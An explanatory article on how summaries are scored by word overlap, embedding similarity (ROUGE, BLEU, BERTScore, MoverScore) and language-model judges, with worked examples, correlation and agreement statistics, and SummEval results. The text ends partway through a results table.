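# Scoring Summaries by Text Similarity or by a Language Model: Agreement with Human Ratings of Faithfulness, Relevance and Readability

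## What is scored, and how a measure is tested against people

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to shorten a text while keeping its important content. Judging summaries by hand is slow, because somebody has to read both the original and the summary, so most researchers rely on automatic scores. These come in two main kinds. A similarity measure computes how much a summary resembles another text, by comparing either their words or their embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words and sentences. A language-model judge is a large language model that receives criteria in its prompt and returns a rating or a list of errors. How well either kind agrees with careful human readers depends a good deal on which quality the readers rate.

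### Qualities that come apart

Take an invented news item:

> The council of Marlow Bay voted on Monday to close the Harbour Road bridge to lorries from 1 June. Engineers had found cracks in two of its supports in March. Cars and buses may still cross. Repairs will cost £3 million.

This is the source document, the text to summarise. An editor might shorten it to "The Harbour Road bridge will close to lorries from 1 June because of cracks in its supports." Researchers call a human-written summary like this a reference summary, and they compare machine-written summaries with it.

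Suppose a program writes "Cars and buses may still cross the Harbour Road bridge. Repairs will cost £3 million." The source supports both sentences, but they omit the main news, the lorry ban. Another program writes "The Harbour Road bridge will close to all traffic from 1 June because of cracks in its supports." This summary reads well and covers the right event, but it is false.

A summary is faithful if the source supports everything it states, which is not true of the "all traffic" summary. It is relevant if it includes the important content, which the "cars and buses" summary leaves out. Readability covers both fluency (well-formed sentences) and coherence (sentences that fit together). In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), people rated news summaries from 1 to 5 for consistency (the paper's word for faithfulness), relevance, fluency and coherence. As with the invented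 examples, a summary could do well on one quality and badly on another. One machine summary of a story about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover claimed that the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". Experts gave it 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency. Another summary of the same story said the incident was "caught on camera camera camera" and got 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency.

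A summary is faithful if its source supports what it says, so a true statement can still be unfaithful. For example, if the source doesn't support the claim that the bridge opened in 1936, adding that date would be unfaithful even if it were correct. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) likewise uses the article as the only standard of fact, and lists information from outside it as one type of factual error.

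An extractive system copies sentences from the source, while an abstractive system writes new ones. Copying protects faithfulness fairly well, but not completely. A system that copied only "Engineers had found cracks in two of its supports in March" would leave "its" with nothing to refer to, which Pagnoni and colleagues count as a factual error.

### Comparing with the reference or with the source

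The "all traffic" summary contains 16 of the 17 words in the editor's reference, while the faithful one about cars and buses contains five. A score that counts words shared with the reference would be much higher for the false summary. This is partly fair, since the false summary does pick the right topic. But resemblance to a reference is weak evidence of faithfulness, because one wrong word barely lowers the score and a true detail that the editor left out doesn't raise it.

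Comparing a summary with its source has a different weakness. Any sentence copied from the source matches it perfectly, however trivial, so a summary can score high on similarity even if its choice of content is useless. A language-model judge that receives the source can in principle check for both faults if prompted to do so.

The same measure can compare a summary with different texts. BERTScore, for example, matches the words of two texts by their embeddings. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, computed it against reference summaries. Pagnoni and colleagues computed it against the source article, although they scored word overlap against the reference in the same study. Results from the two set-ups do not belong in one ranking.

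Human ratings also differ in what the summary is compared with. Fabbri and colleagues showed their raters the source article. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) instead broke each reference summary into up to 16 short facts and had crowd workers mark which ones a machine summary conveyed. That procedure favours measures that also use the reference, and references can be poor. Many in the widely used CNN/DailyMail news collection are bullet points run together, sometimes with a prompt to click for more news, and the experts in *SummEval* rated them lower for consistency than the output of most systems.

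### Correlation and agreement

To validate a measure, researchers collect summaries from several systems (programs that write summaries), have people rate them, score the same summaries with the measure, and compare the ratings with the scores. Three correlation coefficients are common, and all run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation.

Pearson's r is high when the points lie near a rising straight line. For human ratings x and measure scores y, with means x̄ and ȳ:

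r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of scores. Kendall's τ compares how people and the measure order each pair of items. If the orders match for P pairs and are opposite for Q pairs, then without ties τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q), so a τ of 0.6 means that the orders match for 80% of the pairs. Ratings from 1 to 5 produce many ties, so most studies use τ-b, a variant that adjusts the denominator for them.

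None of the three registers whether the scores themselves match. Krippendorff's alpha does. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The version of alpha for evenly spaced scales measures disagreement as the squared difference between two ratings. Observed disagreement is the average over pairs of ratings of the same item, and expected disagreement is the average over all pairs of ratings, regardless of item. Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is at chance level, and can fall below 0 when raters disagree systematically. Social scientists customarily require an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8.

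Suppose people rate four summaries 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge rates them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The order is the same, so the Spearman and Kendall correlations are both 1. The Pearson correlation is also 1, because the judge's rating is exactly one point lower each time. Krippendorff's alpha is lower because it counts that gap as disagreement. The average squared difference between the two ratings of each summary is 1, and the average over all pairs of the eight ratings is 24/7. Alpha is 1 − 7/24, or about 0.71.

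The same judge gets a much lower alpha when all the summaries are good. If people give 4, 4, 5, 5 and the judge gives 3, 3, 4, 4, the judge is still one point low on every summary and the rank correlations are still 1. But the pooled ratings now cover a narrower range, so the expected disagreement shrinks to 8/7 and alpha drops to 0.13.

*SummEval*'s experts gave most summaries nearly full marks for fluency. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two language-model judges with those experts and found alphas between 0.47 and 0.65 on the other three qualities, but −0.38 and −0.19 on fluency. A judge could get such low alphas on fluency because it is merely stricter than the experts or because it cannot tell fluent writing from clumsy writing, and alpha alone does not distinguish the two.

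Some studies therefore report the offset by itself. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for language models, gives the average signed difference between judges' and people's scores alongside the correlations. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits a statistical model to the *SummEval* ratings to estimate each rater's severity separately from the quality of the summary. The offset matters to a hospital that rejects every summary scoring below 4, but someone choosing the better of two systems can ignore it.

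### Ranking systems and ranking summaries

When several systems summarize the same documents, a measure's scores can be correlated with human ratings in more than one way. System-level correlation averages each system's scores and ratings over all documents, then correlates the averages. Summary-level correlation, as Bhandari and colleagues define it, correlates the scores and ratings of the different systems' summaries for each document, then averages the correlations over documents.

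The two can give opposite results. Here three invented systems summarise three documents. Each cell shows the human rating (1 to 5), then the measure's score (0 to 100).

| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 5 / 40 | 4 / 85 | 3 / 40 | 4 / 55 |
| System B | 4 / 45 | 3 / 60 | 2 / 45 | 3 / 50 |
| System C | 3 / 50 | 2 / 35 | 1 / 50 | 2 / 45 |

People and the measure both rank A above B above C on average, so the system-level τ is 1. But the measure reverses the order on documents 1 and 3 (τ = −1) and gets it right only on document 2 (τ = 1). The summary-level τ is the mean of these three values, −0.33. The averages still come out in the right order because the measure's scores for the systems differ so widely on document 2. With a hundred documents, the gap between the two figures usually doesn't depend on one document. Random errors on single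 summaries cancel out in the averages, so even a slight tendency to favour better systems shows up there.

Some measures agree with human ratings much better when comparing systems than when comparing the outputs of a single system. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, tested 32 measures on six sets of human ratings, one for summaries and the others for tasks such as translation and dialogue. Averaged over the six sets, BERTScore's correlation with human ratings was 0.60 across systems but −0.02 across the outputs of a single system. For GPT-4-turbo, used as a judge on a 1-to-5 scale, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.31. However, for extractive summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, Bhandari and colleagues found that most measures were better at comparing summaries than systems.

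There are other reasons to be cautious about a high system-level correlation. Tests rarely include more than a couple of dozen systems, so the estimates are imprecise. For ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs shared with the reference, Deutsch and colleagues cite a 95% interval of −0.09 to 0.84 on the *SummEval* data, so the measure could be useless or very good. The systems tested also tend to differ a lot in quality, which makes them easy to rank. Research papers typically claimed improvements of about 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, the single-word version. For pairs of systems that close, Deutsch and colleagues found almost no correlation between ROUGE-1 and human rankings.

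Differences between systems can make a measure seem better at recognising good summaries than it is, and partial correlation removes their effect. When all nine cells of the table are pooled, Pearson's r is 0.20. Subtracting each system's average rating and average score leaves human ratings of +1, 0, −1 in every row, and measure scores of −15, +30, −15 for A, −5, +10, −5 for B and +5, −10, +5 for C. The correlation between these remainders is exactly 0, so the 0.20 came entirely from differences between systems.

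Pagnoni and colleagues compute their correlations on such remainders, controlling for the dataset as well as the system. Their summaries come from two news collections, and the summaries from one contain far more factual errors than those from the other. Without the control for dataset, a measure could correlate with the human ratings just by giving low scores to every summary from the more error-prone collection, even if it detected no errors.

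### Checking the people

These tests use human ratings as the standard, but those ratings can be unreliable too. Fabbri and colleagues had five crowd workers and three experts rate the same summaries under the same instructions, and the two groups' average ratings were almost uncorrelated.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reused those ratings to test a language-model judge. Its scores correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, depending on the quality being rated, and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers' ratings. Each crowd worker's ratings correlated above 0.6 with the average of the others, so the crowd workers were not answering at random. But their ratings varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system that had summarised it, which makes them useless for comparing systems. A high alpha among raters would not have revealed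 this, because it measures only whether they agree with one another.

Crowd workers can agree closely with experts. Pagnoni and colleagues gave theirs a tutorial and a qualification test, had them judge one sentence at a time, and kept checking their work with planted errors. The workers' majority judgment agreed with an expert's, with a Cohen's kappa (a chance-corrected agreement score for category labels) of 0.86.

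Agreement among human raters also varies with the quality being rated. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations* (2024) reports alphas among *SummEval*'s human raters of 0.80 for consistency and 0.41 for relevance. People mostly agree on whether a statement is supported, but much less on what is important. A measure's modest correlation with relevance ratings may therefore reflect disagreement among the raters as much as weakness in the measure.

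For this reason, He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, hold one person out of the panel and score both that person and the judge against the other raters. On software texts, including summaries of computer code, the best judges from earlier studies fell below that human baseline overall. Narayanan ran a similar comparison on the news summaries, where one expert correlated 0.76 on average with the rest of the expert panel and the judge correlated 0.55. The 0.76 is probably too high, because the experts could see one another's first-round scores when they revised their own.

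## How word overlap and embedding similarity produce a score

A correlation with human ratings shows how well a measure does, but not why. For similarity measures the arithmetic explains much of it, and three short sentences are enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose an editor has written this reference summary of a news article:

> The council rejected the bridge plan on Monday.

Two programs summarise the same article:

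> A: The council approved the bridge plan on Monday.
>
> B: Councillors turned down the proposed bridge on Monday.

A is false and B is true, yet most of the measures in this section score A higher.

### Counting shared words

The usual measure of n-gram overlap for summaries is ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "the bridge plan" contains three 1-grams and two 2-grams. ROUGE-N counts the n-grams that the summary shares with the reference and divides by one of two totals:

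recall R = shared n-grams / n-grams in the reference

precision P = shared n-grams / n-grams in the summary

Many papers report F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R): F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Each n-gram in the reference can be matched at most once. A summary consisting of the word "the" eight times therefore has a precision of 2/8, because the reference contains "the" twice. Without this rule, its precision would be perfect.

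A has every word of the reference except "rejected", so its ROUGE-1 recall is 7/8. B shares only "the", "bridge", "on" and "Monday", so its recall is 4/8. A is missing two of the reference's seven word pairs, "council rejected" and "rejected the", so its ROUGE-2 recall is 5/7. B has only "on Monday" and gets 1/7. All three sentences have eight words, so precision and F1 equal recall. ROUGE software can reduce words to their stems first, so that "plans" matches "plan", but this doesn't raise B's score because the stem of "councillors" is "councillor", not "council".

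Precision and recall usually differ. The two-word summary "The council" has a ROUGE-1 precision of 1 and a recall of 2/8. A program that returned the entire article would have a recall close to 1 but low precision. Recall alone therefore favours long summaries, and precision alone favours short ones.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For A this is "the council the bridge plan on Monday", seven words, so the recall is 7/8. For B it is "the bridge on Monday", which gives 4/8. A program finds the length by filling in a table. If L(i, j) is the length for the first i words of one text and the first j words of the other, then

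L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1 if word i and word j are the same, and otherwise the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1).

ROUGE-L penalises some changes in word order that short n-grams miss. "The bridge plan rejected the council on Monday" uses exactly the reference's words but makes no sense. Its ROUGE-1 is 8/8 and its ROUGE-2 is 5/7, the same as A's, but its ROUGE-L is 5/8.

BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues designed for machine translation in 2002, is built on precision. It multiplies the precisions p₁ to p₄ for runs of one to four words, takes the fourth root, and applies a penalty for brevity in place of recall:

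BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference, and exp(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the candidate. A's precisions are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5, and its BLEU is 0.59. B shares no run of three words with the reference, so its last two precisions are zero, which makes its BLEU zero. Papineni's team designed BLEU for whole test sets and added up the counts over all the texts before dividing, which makes zeros rare. Versions for single sentences avoid zeros by adding a small constant to the counts.

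None of these counts depends on which word differs, so "The council refused the bridge plan on Monday," a good summary, gets the same ROUGE and BLEU scores as A.

B would score higher if a second editor had written a reference closer to its wording, but *MoverScore* (Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues, 2019) notes that CNN/DailyMail has only one reference per article. METEOR, another measure from machine translation, loosens the matching with stems, lists of synonyms and a table of paraphrases. This requires outside resources for each language and does not always work. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) reports that, given the reference "people like foreign cars", both BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars".

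### Words as vectors, and why opposites lie close together

Embeddings replace the question of whether two words are identical with the question of how alike they are. Each embedding is a vector with several hundred entries, and the cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v is the sum of the products of their matching entries and |u| is the length of u. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

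During training, words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, an idea linguists call the distributional hypothesis. This works well for synonyms, but antonyms end up about as close together because they fit into most of the same sentences, as Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016) explain in *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction*. For example, a newspaper that writes about councils and plans will use "approved" and "rejected" in nearly the same contexts, so a model trained on its articles will probably give the two words similar vectors.

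*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), a study of Turkish synonyms, cites evidence that the problem persists from early word vectors into today's transformer models, even after large-scale training on which texts belong together. Negation causes similar trouble. "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have a high cosine similarity, according to *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), which traces this to the same hypothesis. *Sentence Smith* (2025) made automatic edits that changed a sentence's meaning and recorded which ones confused embedding models. Replacing a word with its antonym accounted for 31% of the confusions, negation for 29%, and replacing a word with a more general one for 9%.

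Researchers can move the vectors of antonyms apart after training. One method, counter-fitting, does this using lists of synonyms and antonyms, but someone has to compile the lists first, as *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) notes.

### One vector for a whole text

The simplest way to compare two texts by embeddings is to average the word vectors of each and take the cosine of the two averages. We can work out the bridge example by hand if we assume that every word vector has length 1, that unrelated words are at right angles, and that "rejected" and "approved" have a similarity of 0.8. (All the similarities in this example are invented.) The sum of the reference's word vectors has a squared length of 10, because "the" occurs twice and contributes 4, and six other words contribute 1 each. The sum for A has the same squared length,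 and the dot product of the two sums is 9 + 0.8, so the cosine is 9.8/10, or 0.98. Dividing the sums by eight to get averages doesn't change the cosine, which ignores length.

B scores much lower. If the pairs "council" and "councillors", "rejected" and "turned", and "plan" and "proposed" each have a similarity of 0.7, its cosine is 0.79. Even if the model represented "approved" and "rejected" as exact opposites, with a similarity of −1, A would still score higher, with a cosine of 0.80.

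Replacing one word changes the cosine less in a longer text. In a summary of 100 different words, on the same assumptions, replacing "rejected" with "approved" lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.998. Real word vectors tend to point partly in the same direction rather than at right angles to each other, which usually raises the cosine of two averages further.

Most recent work uses sentence embeddings instead. A transformer processes the whole text, and the software averages its output vectors or takes the last one as the embedding. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on pairs of texts so that paraphrases end up close together. The model can in principle represent the difference between approving and rejecting a plan, since it processes words in context. But the vector is the same size for a short sentence as for a page, and a single fact is only a small part of what it has to represent.

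*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using the sentence-embedding model SONAR. A 44-word sentence says that funding for Fulbright grants may be available, and a near copy says that it "may very well" be available. The cosine similarity of the two is 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98, so the contradiction scores as slightly more similar than the paraphrase. This is a single example, and other models would give other numbers, but it shows how little a whole-text cosine can change when an edit reverses the meaning.

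### BERTScore: matching token by token

BERTScore keeps a vector for every token (a word or a piece of one) instead of compressing the text into one vector. A language model such as BERT or RoBERTa reads the reference and the summary separately and produces a contextual embedding for each token, so "bank" has one vector in "river bank" and another in "bank loan". The program then computes the cosine similarity of every reference token with every summary token. For each reference token it keeps the highest value, and the average of these is the recall. Doing the same from the summary's side gives the precision. With reference tokens x₁, x₂, … and summary tokens y₁, y₂, …,

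R = average over i of [ max over j of cos(xᵢ, yⱼ) ]

P = average over j of [ max over i of cos(xᵢ, yⱼ) ]

and F1 combines them as before. Zhang and colleagues call the matching greedy, because each token takes its best partner without regard to the others, and several tokens can share one.

The similarities in this bridge plan example are invented. In A, seven of the reference's eight tokens have a match at 1.0, and "rejected" matches "approved" at 0.8, so the recall is 7.8/8 = 0.975. In B, four of the reference's tokens (the second "the", "bridge", "on" and "Monday") have a match at 1.0 and the other four have one at 0.7, so the recall is 6.8/8 = 0.85. A real model would score even identical words slightly below 1.0 when their sentences differ, but the calculation is the same.

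BERTScore gives B 0.85, well above its ROUGE-1 of 0.5, but B still scores below A because BERTScore averages over tokens. A loses 0.2 on one token, while B loses 0.3 on each of four. For B to win, its four paraphrased tokens would need an average similarity above 0.95, or "rejected" would need a best match in A below −0.2, which hardly ever happens because it can pair with any word in the sentence. An embedding model that separated "approved" from "rejected" would therefore narrow the gap without closing it. BERTScore adds up differences whether or not they change the meaning, and a faithful paraphrase can contain many more of them than a copy with one error.

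The same thing happens with real sentences. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 German-to-English translations by their similarity to a human translation, using human judgments, BERTScore and BLEU. One machine translation said that a lack of English was an obstacle to finding work, where the reference said German. People ranked it 558th and BERTScore ranked it 131st. Another had Hungary closing its border on Tuesday night instead of Monday night. People ranked it 413th, BERTScore 135th and BLEU 55th. BERTScore also made errors in the other direction. It ranked the pair "5ft 11in" and "1,80 metres" 551st, although they are about the same height and people ranked the pair 124th.

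Two options change the scores. The first, inverse document frequency (idf) weighting, gives rare words more weight. A token w that appears in a share s(w) of the reference texts gets the weight −log s(w), and the recall becomes a weighted average. Suppose "the" and "on" occur in every reference, "council", "plan" and "Monday" in one in ten, and "bridge" and "rejected" in one in a hundred. The weights are then in the ratio 0 to 1 to 2. "Rejected" now counts for 2/7 of the score instead of 1/8, and A's recall drops to 0.94. B's recall drops to 0.83 because its paraphrases also replace words with higher weights. Zhang and colleagues found that idf weighting clearly helped with image captions, but with translations it sometimes helped a little and sometimes not at all.

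The other option is rescaling. Raw BERTScores crowd into a narrow range, because even unrelated sentences have fairly similar token vectors. Zhang and colleagues compared three English-to-German translation systems with BLEU scores from 0.266 to 0.298, and their BERTScore recalls ran only from 0.848 to 0.866. To spread such scores out, they averaged the BERTScores of a million randomly paired sentences for each language and model. With this baseline b, the rescaled score is

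(score − b) / (1 − b)

If b were 0.8, A's 0.975 would become 0.875 and B's 0.85 would become 0.25. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the summaries or the correlation with human ratings, but a reader who doesn't know whether a paper rescaled its scores can badly misread them.

### MoverScore

In the same year Zhao and colleagues published MoverScore, which replaces greedy matching with an optimal transport problem. Picture the summary's words as piles of earth and the reference's words as holes to fill. The distance between two word vectors is the cost of moving earth from one to the other, and the score depends on the cheapest way of moving all of it:

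minimise Σ F(i, j) × d(i, j)

where F(i, j) is the amount that goes from summary word i to reference word j. Each pile must empty completely and each hole must fill exactly. One word's earth can go to several places, which Zhao and colleagues call soft alignment. Because nothing can stay behind, extra words in the summary and missing words both raise the cost.

B still scores worse than A under this method. For vectors of length 1, the distance is √(2 − 2cos). With equal weights for all words and the similarities from the BERTScore example, A's transport cost is at most 0.08 and B's is at least 0.39. Zhang and colleagues compared optimal and greedy matching under the same conditions on translations into English and found that optimal matching was not consistently better. Other parts of MoverScore did help, such as combining several layers of the model and fine-tuning it on sentence pairs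 that entail or contradict each other, and they also helped BERTScore.

### When the comparison text is the source document

Precision and recall change their meaning when the source document takes the place of the reference:

| Comparison text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reference summary | How much of the summary the human summary also has | How much of the human summary the machine's summary has |
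| Source document | Support: how much of the summary has a match in the source | Coverage: how much of the source has a match in the summary |

Precision against the source comes closest of these measures to measuring faithfulness, but it still does so poorly. Suppose the article reads "The council rejected the bridge plan on Monday. Residents had approved the design in May." Every word of the false summary A occurs in the article, even "approved", so its ROUGE-1 precision against the source is 8/8. The true summary, B, gets 4/8. Longer n-grams help a little. A's ROUGE-2 precision is 6/7 because "council approved" isn't in the article.

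Recall against the source is an equally rough measure of relevance. A 50-word summary of a 1,000-word article cannot have a ROUGE-1 recall above 0.05, however good it is. BERTScore has no such limit, because any number of source tokens can match the same summary token, but it also averages over the whole article, including the parts that any editor would cut. ROUGE-C is a version of ROUGE made for comparing summaries with their sources, but *Evaluation & Hallucination Detection for Abstractive Summaries*, an online survey of the field, reports no follow-up work that demonstrates its validity. The survey finds the same division among measures that generate questions and compare the answers. Those that take their questions from the source agree better with human ratings of relevance, and those that take them from the summary agree better with ratings of consistency.

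Sentence embeddings do badly at checking whether a document supports an answer when the errors are subtle. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested detectors on answers that language models had written from retrieved documents. The main detector combined the cosine similarity between the answer and the closest document, the output of an entailment model, and a count of tokens with no close match. Sinha set the threshold so that the detector would catch about 95% of the unfaithful answers, then counted how many faithful ones it also flagged. When the unfaithful answers came from swapping answers between questions, the detector flagged no faithful ones. On HaluEval, a collection of plausible errors by ChatGPT, it flagged all of the faithful answers, and so did cosine similarity by itself. On RAGTruth, which includes summaries by several models, it flagged 90% of the faithful summaries.

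A threshold set to catch 95% of errors tends to flag many good answers wrongly when the scores for good and bad answers overlap. GPT-4o-mini, the language-model judge in the same experiment, fell short of that 95%, catching 67% of the unfaithful answers and wrongly flagging 7% of the faithful ones. When Sinha loosened the embedding detector to catch the same 67%, it still wrongly flagged about 78% of the faithful answers, so the difference in strictness explains little of the gap in false flags. Sinha suggests that older models invented things wholesale, which moved their text away from the source, while newer models make errors that stay on topic. If so, embedding similarity gets worse at detecting unfaithful answers as summarising systems improve.

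### What a cosine means

A more basic doubt about cosine similarity is that its value can be arbitrary. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed this for some models in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They studied recommender systems that give every user and every item (a film, say) a vector and predict a user's interest from the dot product of the two. Two films might have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. Dividing the second entry of every film vector by ten and multiplying the second entry of every user vector by ten leaves every dot product, and so every prediction, unchanged. But the films become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a cosine of 0.98. Rescaling the first entries instead gives a cosine of −0.98. If the training objective depends only on the predictions, it does not favour any of these versions.

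The proof by Steck and colleagues covers only linear models trained with one of the two objectives they analysed. The other objective, which penalises large user vectors and large item vectors separately, has a unique solution, though that alone doesn't make the resulting cosines meaningful. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but do not prove it. One remedy they suggest is training the model on cosine similarity.

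In *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) responds by building on that remedy. If training forces every vector to have length 1, the rescaling is no longer possible, because stretching an axis would change the vectors' lengths. Cosine similarity then ranks neighbours exactly as ordinary distance does. Normalising the vectors to length 1 after training does not help, because training has already settled on an arbitrary stretch. Bouhsine counts sentence-transformers, a common family of sentence-embedding models, among those that normalise during training.

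The choice of embeddings therefore matters when scoring summaries. The sentence embedders usually used to compare whole texts mostly avoid this problem, but BERTScore normally does not. BERT and RoBERTa learned to predict missing words with no constraint on the length of their vectors, and the program normalises the vectors afterwards. The case for BERTScore rests on how well it has agreed with people in tests, not on the geometry.

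The practical damage from using cosine seems modest. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity formulas on 19 embedding models, using sentence pairs with known degrees of similarity. In ten of the models, the variation is spread fairly evenly over the dimensions of the vectors. For these, the best alternative beat cosine by only 0.001 in Spearman correlation. In the other nine, a few dimensions hold much of the variation and dominate the cosine. Comparing the rank order of the entries instead of their values raised the correlation in these models by 0.053 on average. Most of the models fine-tuned for comparing texts were in the first group. RoBERTa gained 0.057 from switching formulas. The study used vectors for whole sentences, so the gain might not carry over to BERTScore's token vectors.

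*Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that cosine similarity between BERT embeddings understates how similar people think frequent words are, even after controlling for the number of meanings a word has. The paper names BERTScore as one of the measures that rely on these cosines. A summary could therefore score slightly lower for using common words in a new context.

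Even when cosine similarity is well behaved, it measures only the kind of similarity the embedding model was trained to capture. For most models, that is closer to two texts being about the same thing than to both being true, so normalisation would not fix the problem with "approved" and "rejected".

### Input length, model and layer

ROUGE and BLEU work on texts of any length, but the transformer models BERT and RoBERTa read at most 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 English words, and the usual software drops the rest without warning. This rarely matters when a summary is compared with a reference, but it is a serious problem when the summary is compared with its source, because many news articles exceed the limit and clinical notes and patents are much longer. A true statement drawn from the end of a long article then has nothing to match, so precision falls even though the statement is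 correct.

Some newer embedding models accept far longer inputs, but the online survey warns that packing a long document into one vector loses detail. It suggests cutting the document into sections or paragraphs, embedding each one, and comparing the summary with the pieces. The evaluator must then choose whether to keep the best match or average over all of them, though averaging lowers a summary's score for every paragraph it rightly leaves out.

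BERTScore also depends on which model and layer supply the token vectors, since a transformer computes a new vector for each token at every layer. Zhang and colleagues tried every layer of twelve models and, for each model, kept the layer whose scores correlated best with human ratings. This was the 9th layer of 12 for the base version of BERT, the 17th of 24 for the large version of RoBERTa, and the 7th of 24 for the large version of XLNet. Correlations dropped markedly in the final layers. Zhang and colleagues made these choices on machine translations, mostly single sentences, and the software still uses them as defaults for summaries. No configuration was best everywhere, but they recommend RoBERTa-large for English.

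A BERTScore of 0.9 means little unless the reader knows the model, layer, weighting, rescaling and comparison text used to compute it, because two papers may differ on all five.

### Speed, repeatability and credit for paraphrase

Much of the appeal of similarity measures is that they need little computation. ROUGE and BLEU need no special hardware. BERTScore is slower, but Zhang and colleagues scored 2,998 translated sentences with BERTScore in 15.6 seconds on a single consumer graphics card, compared with 5.4 seconds for a common implementation of BLEU. A research team can therefore rescore its system after every small change, even thousands of times.

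Word-overlap and embedding-similarity metrics give the same score each time they compare the same two texts with the same software and settings. Anyone can also trace a ROUGE score back to the words that produced it. A language-model judge can return a different rating on a second run, and its provider can change or withdraw the model.

Embedding similarity improves on word overlap by giving credit for paraphrase. In a set of 560 translations, one reference said that Kingfisher, a retailer, was "closing 60 B&Q outlets across the country", and the machine wrote that it would close 60 stores "nationwide". People ranked this translation 38th. BERTScore, which compares embeddings, ranked it 125th, while BLEU, which measures word overlap, ranked it 530th, near the bottom of the set.

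Embeddings help with word order too. Zhang and colleagues used pairs of questions in which swapping words often changes the meaning, as in "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a true paraphrase scored above a false one, where guessing would give 50%. ROUGE-L scored the true paraphrase higher 54% of the time, and BERTScore did so 69% of the time. On ordinary pairs of questions, the figures were 74% for ROUGE-L and 76% for BERTScore.

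## News summaries rated by experts: the SummEval study

Word overlap was one of the better guides to faithfulness in *SummEval*, the 2020 dataset of rated news summaries, even though a false summary can share nearly every word with a good one. Fabbri and colleagues found that ROUGE-3, which counts shared runs of three words, ranked systems for consistency much as three experts did, with a Kendall correlation of 0.71. The summarisers of that period copied long passages from the articles, which accounts for much of the result and makes it weak evidence about the systems people use now.

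### Collecting the ratings

Fabbri and colleagues picked 100 articles at random from the CNN/DailyMail test set and collected 16 systems' summaries of each. Most of the systems came from papers published between 2017 and 2019. One, LEAD-3, returns an article's first three sentences. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, which makes 12,800 sets of four ratings. Two of the experts had published papers on summarisation, and the third had written an undergraduate thesis on it. The crowd workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and each had completed at least 10,000 approved tasks.

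The experts agreed less than the crowd workers at first, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.49. They then went back over the scores that differed by more than two points, and alpha rose to 0.71, though some of the rise may have come from experts deferring to one another's first scores. They still disagreed most on relevance and coherence. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* later compared each expert with the median of the other two and found alphas of 0.75 for consistency, 0.60 for coherence, 0.57 for fluency and 0.42 for relevance.

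One reason the crowd workers' ratings didn't track the experts' seems to be that the workers gave each summary similar scores on all four qualities. The same 2026 paper treated the qualities as four raters and computed alpha for each pair of them. The average was 0.45 for the crowd and 0.05 for the experts. For example, the crowd gave the palace guard summary with the false claim about the manhole cover 3.4 for consistency, and gave the accurate one that repeated the word "camera" 3.2. The experts gave them 2.0 and 5.0. Fabbri and colleagues therefore tested the automatic measures against only the experts' ratings.

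### How the measures ranked the systems

Fabbri and colleagues computed system-level correlations, using Kendall's τ. Measures that need a reference had 11 per article, the original and ten that an earlier project had collected. This is a selection of the results:

| Measure | Compared with | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | References | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
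| ROUGE-2 | References | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-3 | References | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
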